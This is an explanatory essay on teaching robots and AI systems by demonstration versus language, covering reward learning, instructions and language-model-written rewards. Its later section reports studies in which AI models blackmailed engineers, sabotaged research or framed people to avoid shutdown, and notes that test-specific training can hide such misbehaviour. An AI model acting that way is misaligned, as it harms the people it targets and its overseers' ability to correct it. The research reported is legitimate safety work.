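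The second network is a Q-function. It estimates the total reward that will follow an action, where the reward is 1 if the robot completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. Its estimate is close to the chance of success, but a little lower when success is still many steps away. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The cloned policy suggests several dozen different chunks of movement.
2. The Q-function scores each of them.
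3. The robot carries out a weighted average of the suggestions, with higher weights for better scores.
4. After a round of attempts, the program adds all of them to its data, including the failures, and trains the Q-function again.

The weights are proportional to the exponential of the score, so a suggestion scoring 0.6 counts 1.35 times as much as one scoring 0.3.

Giridhar and colleagues tried this on a two-armed robot, which started from 100 demonstrations and then practised in five rounds of 20 attempts. Success at stacking cups rose from 40 to 90 per cent, and at putting a card in a wallet from 25 to 80 per cent. Part of the improvement came before any practice. The Q-function had learned from the same demonstrations as the policy, and using it to choose movements raised the two rates to 65 and 40 per cent. Retraining the policy on its successful attempts alone reached only 55 and 30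 per cent, so the failed attempts were useful too.

In simulation, the robot practised much more for a smaller improvement. Over ten rounds of 100 attempts per task, average success rose from 83 to 91 per cent on 47 two-armed tasks, and from 90 to 99 per cent on ten long tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. These policies were already good at the start, so they had fewer failures to correct.

This improvement required robot time and a person to judge whether each real attempt had succeeded. Judging success is much easier than demonstrating the task or labelling actions for DAgger. But Q-Planning can choose only among movements that the cloned policy sometimes generates, so it can't learn a task at which the policy never succeeds. With 12 demonstrations, ACT put the ball in the basket once in 40 attempts. At that rate, a round of 20 attempts would have a 60 per cent chance of including no successes.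 Collecting a few dozen more demonstrations would probably be a better use of the operator's time at that stage.

Robots can also practise in a simulator. Docca describes a company, MicroAGI, that trained GR00T 2 this way to swap Ethernet cables, using AI agents to build and adjust the simulated workspace. The agents do much of the setup work that an engineer would otherwise have to do for each task.

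### Demonstrations without a demonstrator

A computer can also multiply a few demonstrations or generate new ones. NVIDIA offers software that turns a small number of human demonstrations into large numbers of simulated ones. For GR00T N1.5, an earlier model in the GR00T series, researchers used DreamGen to make artificial robot recordings. NVIDIA reports that with 50 of these recordings for each behaviour, the robot learned eight new kinds of action.

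*Ego2X* (2026) turns ordinary first-person videos into robot demonstrations. The program identifies where the person's hand touches the object, which grip it uses and roughly how hard it presses. It then plans movements that make a robot hand or gripper touch the object in the same places, and checks in a simulator that they work. Because the program describes the action in terms of the object rather than the hand, one video can serve several kinds of robot. Training on the results improved an existing policy's success rate by 26.5 per cent, with no expert demonstrations in the simulator.

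These methods replace the operator's time with computation and with knowledge built into a simulator or a video model. If that knowledge is wrong, generating more recordings will repeat the error. For instance, a simulator with incorrect friction may record a grip as successful when it would slip in reality. *Ego2X* estimates forces from how the video looks instead of measuring them, and it has trouble locating contact points when the hand hides much of the object. Its developers had not yet finished testing it on a physical robot.

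## What a sentence conveys that a demonstration does not

A demonstration shows somebody acting on a rule in one case, and the learner has to guess the rule from it. A sentence can state the rule itself. This works only if the speaker and the learner share the concepts in the sentence and the speaker knows the rule well enough to put it into words.

A program needed trips on two different roads to learn that the toll-road driver treats a toll like a five-minute delay. The driver could instead say, "A toll is worth five minutes to me." In terms of the two weights, this means c = 5m, which is all the program needs to choose between the roads, but it doesn't show how consistently the driver chooses. To predict that too, the program can combine c = 5m with the equation from the first road, 10m − c = ln 4, which gives m ≈ 0.28 without any trips on the second road.

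The sentence's value depends on how well the driver knows the answer. An estimate from 100 trips on each road has a standard error of about 0.7 minutes. One sentence is worth those 200 trips if people's statements about tolls are typically wrong by the same amount, but only about 25 trips if they are typically wrong by two minutes. Tolls are an easy case, because people are used to thinking about minutes and money. The weights that Abbeel and Ng couldn't specify for their own driving would be much harder to state.

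### One rule out of 256

Suppose an object can be pink or blue, square or triangular, and solid or hollow. That makes eight kinds of object. If each kind is either good or bad, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The sentence "Solid pink shapes and hollow blue shapes are good" specifies one of them.

A demonstration gives direct information only about the kinds of object it includes. If a teacher collects a solid pink square and a solid pink triangle, the learner knows the value of two kinds, and 64 rules still fit. One of the simplest is that everything pink is good. A learner who settled on that rule would be wrong about four of the eight kinds, the same number as random guessing would get wrong on average.

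In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) used these eight kinds of object in an online game for pairs of people. The learner had eight seconds to move a figure around the screen and collect objects, each worth plus or minus one point. The learner saw only the objects' shapes and colours, while the teacher also saw their values but couldn't move the figure. After each round, the teacher either sent chat messages or replayed the round while the learner watched. After ten rounds, the learner stated the value of each of the eight kinds.

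The first experiment, with 416 people, compared three levels of difficulty. The easiest rules depended on one feature, the middle ones on a combination of two, and the hardest on all three. Learners did worse as the rules became more complex. Those who received messages did better than those who watched demonstrations, and their advantage grew with complexity. The paper's regression model implies that language multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.2 for the easiest rules, 2.3 for the middle ones and 3.6 for the hardest.

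Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to settle on rules that were too simple. Both groups oversimplified the hardest rules, but those who watched demonstrations also oversimplified the rules of medium difficulty. The statistical evidence for this difference is fairly weak (p = 0.045). Sumers and colleagues add that some teachers may have simplified the rule deliberately, because a rough version was enough to raise the learner's score.

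### Hiding the colours from the teacher

The second experiment, with 568 people, left out the hardest rules and tested whether language had done better because teachers could name the features. Some teachers saw which objects were good or bad, but not their colour, shape or fill. They couldn't write "pink", so they had to describe where particular objects were or which ones the learner had just collected.

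This made teaching by chat much less effective. Even with the easiest rules, pairs who used chat without shared features scored fewer points over the whole game than pairs who used demonstrations. Demonstrations worked about as well as before, because a teacher can collect good objects without having a name for them.

The chat messages could still have contained enough information. One teacher listed the value of every object in every round. But teachers who couldn't see the features generally wrote more than the others and taught less, because a learner can't easily apply one round's list of object values to the next round.

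With the middle rules, teachers and learners who used chat both rated the game easy when they shared the features and hard when they didn't. With demonstrations, teachers rated it easy but learners rated it hard. About three quarters of the demonstrations simply earned the highest possible score, so the learner had to work out why the teacher had chosen those objects.

An earlier study by Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), also called *Show or Tell?*, found the same weakness in language. Its objects were worth between −10 and 10 points. Circles added points, squares subtracted them and triangles were worth nothing. The colour determined how many points a circle added or a square subtracted. The table gives the average final scores of 164 pairs.

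| Teaching method | Teacher saw values, shapes and colours | Teacher saw only values |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

People who received chat messages from a teacher who couldn't see the features averaged 59, the same as people who played alone. People who could see the values for themselves averaged 168.

Chat had no real advantage in score, even when the teacher saw everything, probably because a learner who collects every circle already does quite well. But it conveyed finer distinctions. Only learners who received chat from a teacher with the full view gave enough extra weight to the most valuable colour of circle. Those who watched demonstrations learned more reliably that circles in general were good. If a teacher collects three circles and scores 18, the learner can't tell that two were worth 8 points and one 2. Sumers and colleagues suggested starting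 with demonstrations of the general behaviour and then correcting the details in words.

### Agents that start without words

The people in these games had shared words like "pink" since childhood. In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023) tested whether language would still have an advantage without such words. They trained pairs of neural networks, a teacher and a student, from scratch. The teacher knew how many points each colour and shape was worth, and the student had to choose the best of three objects. The teacher could send either two examples of good choices or ten symbols from a vocabulary of 80 that had no meaning at first.

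With three colours and three shapes, demonstrations worked better than language on assignments of points that weren't in the networks' training data, but language worked better with four or more of each. Going from three to six of each raises the number of possible assignments from 36 to 518,400, and the number of possible three-object examples from 84 to 7,140. Yu and colleagues suggest that the number of useful generalisations, such as "red is good", grows much more slowly.

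The students learned more from symbols than from examples, even though symbols allowed fewer possible messages. With four colours and four shapes, five symbols can form about 3 billion messages, while a teacher can choose five examples in about 450 billion ways. When the teachers had trained on only 5 per cent of the possible assignments, students who received symbols did much better than chance, while those who received examples did no better than chance. In that case the teachers who sent symbols used only two different messages, so each message must have stood for something that many assignments had in common.

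But the networks did develop shared concepts, because each pair trained together for 128,000 games. The symbols were an efficient way to teach a new assignment only after that training.

### How much one choice can reveal

Demonstrations, comparisons and sentences seem very different, but a program can treat all of them as choices. In a comparison, a person watches two trajectories and says which is better. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe each kind of evidence by a set of options and a *grounding function* ψ, which translates an option into behaviour by the robot. If the person is Boltzmann-rational, the probability of choosing option c under reward r is

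P(c | r) ∝ exp(β r(ψ(c))),

where β is again the person's consistency. If an option stands for several trajectories, the formula uses their average reward.

| Evidence | Options | What the chosen option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | That trajectory |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have produced | That trajectory |
| Sentence | Every sentence the person might have said | All trajectories that fit the sentence, equally weighted |

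The framework also covers less obvious evidence, such as a person switching a robot off. The person could have left it running, so the robot can infer that stopping was better than whatever it was about to do.

A choice among N options carries at most log₂ N bits, where one bit is enough to halve a set of equally likely possibilities. A comparison has two options, so it carries at most one bit, as *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) also notes. Picking one rule out of 256 therefore takes at least eight comparisons, even if the person never makes a mistake and every question splits the remaining rules in half.

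A trip on the toll road or the free road is also a choice between two options, and it usually carries less than one bit because drivers are inconsistent. Suppose the program initially gives each road an equal probability of being the driver's favourite, and the driver takes the favourite on 80 per cent of trips. One trip then carries 0.28 bits. If the program instead has to estimate how many minutes a toll is worth, and initially gives every whole number from 1 to 16 the same probability, a reliable answer of "five" carries four bits.

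A longer demonstration can reveal much more, because the person could have done many other things. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot has to cross a room with a rug. Comparing a path over the rug with a path around it shows only that the rug should be avoided, since both paths end at the goal. A demonstration of the path around it also shows that reaching the goal is good, because the person could have stopped somewhere else. In simulations with three unknown weights, demonstrations narrowed down the reward fastest at first, while comparisons were more useful later for fine-tuning. However, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes a simple environment in which changing a few settings reverses which kind of evidence is more informative.

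Much of the information in a demonstration may have little to do with the objective. A 17-second recording of the robot arm putting the green ball in the basket contains about 500 sets of joint positions. These positions are useful for learning how to move the arm, but the instruction to leave the red balls alone takes only a few words.

A person's choice of subject can be informative too. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, a person watches a single trajectory and comments on it, for instance by asking the robot to change its distance from the stove. The person could have commented on anything else, so the program infers that this distance matters. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that is told not to go into the water. Standing still would obey the instruction, but someone who wanted the robot to stand still would probably have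 said so. Such inferences, like those from demonstrations, can be wrong if the program has an inaccurate model of what else the person considered saying or doing.

### Saying what to do or what matters

Someone who wants the van to avoid the school could say "Take the ring road" or "Passing the school is as bad as five extra minutes." Either sentence is enough on the original map, but when the exit from the ring road closes, only the second helps the van choose a new route.

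Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, call these an *instruction* and a *description*. An instruction gives part of a policy, and a description gives part of a reward function. In their model, a sentence's value depends on H, the number of choices the learner will make after hearing it:

value = (1/H) × reward now + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in later situations.

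"How to Talk So AI Will Learn" uses the example of a guide advising tourists who pick mushrooms. The mushrooms come in three colours and three patterns, and each patch contains three of the nine kinds. An instruction such as "Take the spotted red one" helps in a new patch only if that kind grows there, which happens in one patch out of three. A description such as "Spots are good" applies in about three patches out of four, because any spotted kind makes it relevant. In simulations, instructions worked best for a single choice, and descriptions worked better when the learner would make more choices alone.

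In an experiment, 99 participants chose 2,772 sentences from menus, much as the model predicted. They mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to those who would go on to others. A program learned more from these sentences when it accounted for why the speaker had chosen them. Its average reward on later choices was 0.94, compared with 0.79 when it interpreted the sentences literally.

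One sentence of advice was still only a modest substitute for experience. Over 25 choices, a learner with no advice earned 12.1 points less than the maximum. The best use of one sentence cut this shortfall by just over a fifth, to 9.4 points.

Descriptions can also cover things that aren't present. A guide can warn about a poisonous mushroom before anyone finds one, and a driver can explain what to do if a child runs into the road. To demonstrate the response, the driver would have to wait for this to happen or stage it.

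### What speakers leave unsaid

Some general sentences are less precise than the one about pink and blue shapes. "Birds fly" is true even though penguins don't. *How many observations is one generic worth?* (Tessler, Bridgers and Tenenbaum) discusses a model in which hearing such a sentence has the same effect on a listener's beliefs as seeing one example chosen by a teacher. If the model is right, a loose generalisation may convey no more than a single good demonstration.

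People also leave a lot for the listener to work out. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, showed 50 people videos of 15 robot tasks and asked how they would tell another person to do them. The average instruction had 9.1 words for tasks with one movement and only 15.8 for tasks with three or more. The share of actions, objects and destinations that people named directly fell from 89 to 27 per cent. For example, they might ask for everything to be sorted by colour instead of listing every object.

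Xu and Wu then used 120 simulated tasks to test how well robot policies handled such instructions. The table gives the results for π0.5, the best of the three policies they tried. Each row changes one aspect of the full instruction.

| Instruction | Success |
|---|---|
| Names every action, object and destination | 38.0% |
| Identifies things by their appearance or position | 35.2% |
| States the result, such as "The banana should be in the bowl" | 33.5% |
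| Leaves out which objects or destinations | 26.9% |
| States only an intention, such as "I want to clear the table" | 22.8% |

The policy performed fairly well when it could find the missing information in the scene, but much worse when it had to infer the goal. People have similar problems understanding each other. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists imprecise speech and cultural differences in language use among the reasons it is hard to learn a reward from words.

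Naming a task doesn't provide the skill to do it. Even with the most complete instructions, only 38 per cent of attempts succeeded.

### Movement, pace and touch

Some skills are *tacit*, meaning people can use them but can't fully put them into words. Sumers, Ho and colleagues point out that teachers of music, dance, cooking, sport, martial arts and medical procedures still demonstrate a great deal, even though these fields all have large specialised vocabularies. They caution that their results concern rules about features, and that the balance between language and demonstration may be different for physical skills.

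Even simple movements are hard to describe in words. In *Just Like This*, El Alaoui, Bigham and Rekimoto (2026) asked 12 people to recreate animations of opening doors, flying birds and waving flags by talking to a computer. With speech alone, participants finished 47 per cent of the trials. When they could also point and show the motion with their hands, they finished 89 per cent. For example, a person could show how a door opens by tracing an arc in the air, and the program would estimate the hinge, range and speed. The person could then say "slower" to adjust the result.

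The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from demonstrating. Participants pointed in about 80 per cent of their turns and demonstrated a motion in only 21 per cent. They also decided when a trial was finished, and the study didn't establish that the extra inputs made their animations more accurate.

Small details of a demonstrated movement can greatly affect how well a robot learns. *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026) describes simulations in which every demonstration completed the task, but differences in path, timing or the angle of contact lowered the trained robot's success rate by 70 percentage points on average. Few people would think to mention such details, but people can learn to demonstrate them well. Robots trained by novices who had practised with visual guidance had a success rate at moving blocks 63 percentage points higher than robots trained by other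 novices.

A movement can be written down, but the description is long. *JustRUA* (2026) reports tests in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a two-armed robot. In a task with game tiles, the model never passed a tile from one arm to the other until it received a demonstration, either as 16 still images or as a written trajectory. The written trajectories averaged about 16,000 characters per task. Both forms conveyed the plan, but in both runs the robot used a different grip from the demonstration's for the final push and knocked over the row of tiles.

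Force is hard to convey with either a sentence or a demonstration. "Press gently" doesn't specify how much force to use, and a demonstration conveys force well only if the equipment measures it.

### When words and choices disagree

Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, which people report, from *revealed preferences*, which an observer infers from their choices. The two can conflict. The driver who wrongly thinks the toll road is closed might say that a toll is as bad as five extra minutes of driving, although the recorded trips suggest a much stronger dislike of tolls.

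In the framework of Jeon and colleagues, a program can combine the driver's statement with their trips by multiplying the probabilities of the two under each possible reward. This assumes that the program models both correctly. If its model of the trips leaves out the driver's false belief, enough trips will outweigh the statement, even though it is correct. It would be better for the program to treat the conflict as a sign that its model is missing something, and ask the driver why they never take the toll road.

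Sometimes people's choices are a better guide to their preferences than what they say. A driver who has never thought about what a toll is worth may give the first number that comes to mind. Asking again won't necessarily correct that number, but observing more trips will improve the estimate from behaviour if the model of the driver is right. In other cases, it isn't clear which preference should count, as when someone sincerely says they prefer a larger, later payment but takes the smaller one when it falls due.

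Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that behaviour alone can't reveal what people want also applies to language. Speaking is behaviour, and someone with the opposite preferences who always said the opposite of what they meant would produce the same sentences, so a learner has to assume that people usually mean what they say. The mushroom experiment gives this assumption some support. The model of Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues predicted that participants would exaggerate when this led tourists to better mushrooms, but participants regularly chose the true description. However, they had nothing to gain by misleading anyone, unlike a delivery driver whose employer asks how much the driver cares about avoiding the school.

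## Systems that are told what matters, and the demonstrations this saves

One way to measure the value of a sentence is to count the examples it replaces. Le Scao and Rush (2021) did this in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* for text classification, where a model reads a text and chooses a label. Each labelled text is in effect a one-step demonstration, with the text as the state and the label as the action. They trained two versions of RoBERTa, a 355-million-parameter language model. One had a new output layer, which had to learn what each label meant from the examples alone. The other had a prompt that turned the task into filling a gap. For yes-or-no questions about a passage, the prompt put "Based on the previous passage" before the question, and the model had to fill the gap after the question with "Yes" or "No".

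Le Scao and Rush repeated this with training sets of different sizes, starting at ten examples, and measured how many extra examples the version without a prompt needed to reach the same accuracy. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, it needed about 3,500 more. On six other tasks it needed between 90 and 750 more. On the eighth, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the version with the prompt needed about 420 more. The prompt saved an average of about 645 examples across all eight tasks, but most of that comes from MNLI, and the median is about 285.

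Much of this saving depended little on what the words meant. In a control experiment, Le Scao and Rush kept the prompt but replaced answers such as "yes" and "no" with random first names, so the model had to learn from examples which name stood for which answer. On MNLI, the prompt still saved about 3,350 examples. On the yes-or-no questions, it saved about 60 per cent as many as it had with the original answers, and on RTE, a smaller task similar to MNLI, it saved none. Webson and Pavlick (2022), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, found that models learned about as fast with many irrelevant or misleading prompts as with sensible ones. A prompt can apparently save examples just by making a task look more like the text the model originally learned from.

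### Marking the parts of a scene that matter

Later work on robots uses the content of an instruction more directly. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) studied a robot arm that hands a person a mug of coffee. The scene also contains a table and a laptop, and 19 numbers describe the positions and rotations of everything in it. People may care about the mug's angle and its distance from the table, the laptop, the person's body and the person's face. Each of the five features can be good, bad or irrelevant, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences, not counting the one in which nothing matters.

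If a demonstrated path bends around the laptop, it may also pass close to the person, so a reward for approaching the person would fit it equally well. Earlier language-conditioned IRL gave the reward network the instruction as an extra input, but the network could still latch onto an irrelevant number that happened to vary with the right one. Masked IRL also uses the instruction to limit what the network responds to:

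1. A person demonstrates a path and gives an instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop."
2. The language model GPT-4o receives the instruction and a description of the 19 numbers, and marks each number as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). Here it should mark only the positions of the robot's hand and the laptop as relevant.
3. A neural network learns a reward from the demonstrations by maximum entropy IRL. During training, the program adds random noise to each irrelevant number in turn and penalises the network if its reward changes.

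For each recorded state s, the penalty is

λ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|.

Here ℓ is the instruction, mⱼ is the mark for number j, s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state with noise added to that number alone, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is 1 and noise in the person's position changes the reward by 0.3, the penalty rises by 0.3. Noise in the laptop's position adds nothing to the penalty.

Deleting the irrelevant numbers would be simpler, but GPT-4o sometimes marks the wrong ones, and the network can't learn from a deleted number. With a penalty, it can still use a wrongly marked number if the demonstrations give strong enough evidence for it. In simulation, deletion worked well with perfect marks but poorly with GPT-4o's, especially as the number of demonstrations grew.

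Hwang and colleagues scored each method by how often its reward picked the better of two unfamiliar paths. Masked IRL generalised well from as few as five demonstrations per preference, while language-conditioned IRL needed up to 4.7 times as many to do equally well. If the number of demonstrations needed is proportional to the number of weights, as in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theory, reducing 19 inputs to the six coordinates of the hand and the laptop would save about two thirds of the demonstrations. Their theory doesn't cover neural networks, but the saving in the experiment is similar.

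Both methods received the same instructions, so the figure of 4.7 measures the benefit of using an instruction to mark what is relevant. It doesn't measure how many demonstrations a robot would need without instructions. For tests on a real arm, two experts recorded 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences by moving the arm by hand. The shortfall between the paths Masked IRL chose and the best available ones was 45 per cent smaller than for language-conditioned IRL, and 59 per cent smaller with perfect marks, so better marks would help further.

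### Clearing up a vague instruction

Hwang and colleagues also tested instructions that omitted the object, such as "Stay close", or named only an object, such as "Table". They gave the language model GPT-5 the vague instruction, the demonstration, and the shortest path between the same two points. If the shortest path runs close to the table and the demonstrated one bends away from it, "Stay away" probably refers to the table.

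GPT-5's suggestions included the right instruction 76.4 per cent of the time. It made only 1.12 suggestions on average, so it didn't achieve this by listing every possibility. Of the numbers that GPT-4o marked as relevant, 53 per cent were actually relevant when the instructions were vague, about 70 per cent when they had been clarified, and 79 per cent when they were clear from the start.

The demonstration supplies the word missing from the instruction, and the completed instruction then limits which parts of the demonstration the reward can depend on. On unfamiliar preferences, the full method picked the better path 21.4 per cent more often than language-conditioned IRL trained on the vague instructions. The test was fairly easy because only one feature mattered at a time. A path that avoided the table, the laptop and the person at once would leave "Stay away" ambiguous. A wrong clarification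 can also do harm, because the program then penalises the network for responding to the right feature.

### Rewards written by language models

A language model can also write the entire reward function. In Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, a language model reads a description of a task and writes a reward as computer code. A reinforcement learning program trains a policy with that reward, and the language model uses the results to revise the code. Nobody has to demonstrate the task, but the language model has to choose all the weights in the reward.

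Chen and Gombolay (2024), in *ELEMENTAL*, tested Eureka with GPT-4o on nine simulated robot tasks. They compared policies trained with the rewards it wrote to policies trained with the benchmark's own hand-written rewards. In the first round, fewer than half of Eureka's reward functions ran without an error. For ShadowHand, a robot hand, it never produced a working one in six attempts. Code that ran could also reward the wrong thing. For Anymal, a four-legged robot, Eureka's reward had a correlation of −0.86 with the benchmark's own, and the resulting policy did worse than random actions. Newer models make far fewer coding errors than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but better coding alone won't reveal how much a particular person minds one thing compared with another.

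Chen and Gombolay's system, ELEMENTAL, leaves that part to demonstrations. A vision-language model takes the description and pictures of a demonstration and writes code for the features that seem to matter. Maximum entropy IRL then sets the weights to match five demonstrations. The program compares the feature totals of the learned behaviour with those of the demonstrations, and the vision-language model uses the differences to revise its features. The table gives scores for five of the tasks. Higher is better, and each task has its own scale.

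| Task | Random actions | IRL alone | Eureka | ELEMENTAL | Benchmark's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (running) | 0.00 | 0.88 | 6.88 | 8.49 | 7.00 |
| Anymal (walking) | −2.45 | −2.22 | −4.24 | −0.83 | −0.03 |
| Quadcopter (flying) | −1.63 | −1.87 | −0.22 | −0.30 | −0.27 |
| Opening a cabinet | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| AllegroHand (turning an object) | 0.00 | 0.01 | 11.12 | 22.97 | 23.70 |

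Without the written features, IRL barely beat random actions on most tasks, so the demonstrations alone were of little use. With the features, ELEMENTAL scored 42.3 per cent higher than Eureka on average across all nine tasks. Nearly all of this gain came from four tasks: the three in the table where ELEMENTAL's lead was largest, and ShadowHand, where Chen and Gombolay counted Eureka's failure as a 100 per cent improvement. On the other five tasks, the improvement averaged about 4 per cent.

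Chen and Gombolay also tested three altered versions of the Ant task, which reversed the order of the numbers that describe the robot, weakened gravity, or required the robot to run backwards. Eureka's score fell in all three, even though reversing the numbers makes the task no harder. They suspect that GPT-4o had memorised the benchmark's published rewards. ELEMENTAL scored 47 per cent higher than Eureka on average across the three versions.

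The demonstrations in these tests came from programs that had learned the tasks by reinforcement learning, so a workable reward already existed for each one. People's demonstrations would be less consistent. ELEMENTAL also took 168 minutes per task on average, compared with Eureka's 68, mainly because IRL needs repeated runs.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

A reward that works where its author tested it can fail elsewhere, whether a person or a language model wrote it. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that a robot should treat a written reward as evidence about what its author wanted. They assume that the author had a particular environment in mind and tended to choose a reward that leads to good behaviour there. If w stands for the weights the author really wants and w̃ for the written ones, then

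P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w · μ(w̃)),

where μ(w̃) is the list of feature totals that a robot would collect in that environment by maximising the written reward, and β is again a measure of consistency. Combining this with a prior gives a probability for each possible w.

Suppose the delivery firm wrote its reward function for the original map, but the van now works in a town where the shorter route passes a hospital instead of a school. The function has no penalty for passing a hospital, so a van that followed it literally would score the hospital route at 10 − 2 = 8 and the ring road at 7, and take the hospital route. But the original map had no hospital, so the firm had no reason to include a penalty, and leaving it out isn't evidence that the firm doesn't mind the van passing one. If the van instead treats penalties of 0 and 10 as equally likely, the hospital route scores 3 on average, and the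 van takes the ring road.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a similar example, in which a designer who hasn't thought of lava writes a reward for crossing grass and dirt. Their robot avoided lava the first time it encountered any, because it planned for the worst of the rewards that seemed plausible. The same caution would make a delivery van avoid a bakery, unless its prior reflected that people seldom mind vans driving past one.

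This approach also ignores some of what the author wrote, because the formula uses the written weights only to work out what behaviour they produce. On the original map, any school penalty above 1 sends the van round the ring road, so the firm's choice of −5 gives the van no more information than one demonstration of that route would. If the firm chose the number carefully, the van would do better to take it more literally.

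### Comments instead of comparisons

People can also comment on what a robot has just done, as in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*. Before any users give feedback, the program trains on pairs of trajectories, each pair with a sentence that describes how the two differ. It learns to turn trajectories and sentences into lists of numbers, so that adding the list for "move faster" to a trajectory's list gives roughly the list for a faster trajectory.

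If a trajectory has the numbers φ and a user's comment has the numbers ψ, the program assumes that the user would prefer an imaginary trajectory with the numbers φ + ψ. It then adjusts the reward r to make this preference likely, using the probability

exp r(φ + ψ) / (exp r(φ + ψ) + exp r(φ)).

It also trains r to score φ + ψ above the results of other possible comments.

Ten people tried the method with a real robot that had to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. Each person gave 20 comments and, separately, compared 20 pairs of trajectories. In a survey, they scored the comment method 23.9 per cent higher on average, and they also rated the trajectories it chose more highly. Comments took 11.3 per cent less time than comparisons, even though users had to type them, perhaps because users watched one trajectory instead of two. Nine of the ten found comments time-efficient, while only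 one said this of comparisons. But eight found comparisons convenient and only six found comments convenient, which suggests that thinking of something to say takes some effort.

In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) let the program choose which trajectory to show next. It looks for one that the person can comment on confidently but whose comment it can't predict. In another study with ten people, this raised survey scores by a further 8.31 per cent compared with picking trajectories at random.

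Preparation for the real robot took 321 recorded trajectories and 496 sentences, most of them variations generated by a language model. That much work wouldn't be worthwhile for a single user, but it can be reused for everyone who uses the robot for that task. The program still can't interpret a comment about an object that wasn't in those recordings.

### Principles for language models

Developers of language models can also show good behaviour or explain what makes it good. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which used a short list of written principles instead of people's judgements about which answers were harmful. People still compared answers for helpfulness. A model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to the principles, and was then trained on the rewritten answers. It also judged which of two answers fitted a principle better, and these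 judgements provided a reward for reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's current document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), is far more detailed. It describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and Anthropic uses the text in training.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways of teaching such values. They tested models in fictional dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal or avoid shutdown by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of these tests. The researchers then gave it different kinds of extra training, all using text written by language models.

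| Extra training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The second and third rows both use examples in which the AI always declines to misbehave, and they differ mainly in how fully the AI explains why. Without the explanation, the examples give a model little evidence of whether the AI refused on principle or simply moved on to another task. To get fuller explanations, Kutasov and colleagues gave the model that wrote the examples an extra instruction, such as to be open about its uncertainty and oppose deception, then removed the instruction before training.

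Training on the examples of advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much data from dilemmas like those in the test, even though the person, not the AI, faced the difficult choice in the advice examples. Their quality came largely from the constitution. In the last step of preparing them, a model rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of that document. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no extra training. The advice examples are still demonstrations of good answers, so the experiment compares demonstrations that explain a principle well with ones that don't, rather than words with demonstrations.

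In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues came closer to teaching by description alone. They trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well, followed by some ordinary conversations. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The documents also taught the constitution's contents better than the same material rewritten as questions and answers. In a smaller model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

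The methods differed most in how well their effects carried over to other tests. Training on dilemmas similar to the test, even when the examples included ethical reasoning, did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader set of automated audits. The model trained on advice did best overall in those audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on similar dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kind of training. Training on situations like those in the test can therefore make a model look safer than it is, because the test no longer detects the problem. More varied training also helped. Adding descriptions of software tools to ordinary safety exercises improved behaviour in the dilemmas, even though the exercises didn't require the tools.

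Anthropic also reported in 2026 that teaching a model its written specification before alignment training, a method called Model Spec Midtraining, improves how that training generalises. But Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training still often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey lists cyberattacks on real people and attempts to hide forbidden actions among the recent failures of Claude and other AI systems. Kutasov and colleagues had found a sign of the problem in their own experiments. Models trained on the constitution answered questions about values differently depending on whether they were asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think, and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

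## The human text behind language understanding

A delivery van can follow the instruction "Go round, unless it takes more than five minutes longer" only if its software understands English, and software now learns English by imitating enormous amounts of human writing. Giving instructions in language may therefore seem to need few demonstrations only because people already supplied them in that writing.

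### Writing as recorded behaviour

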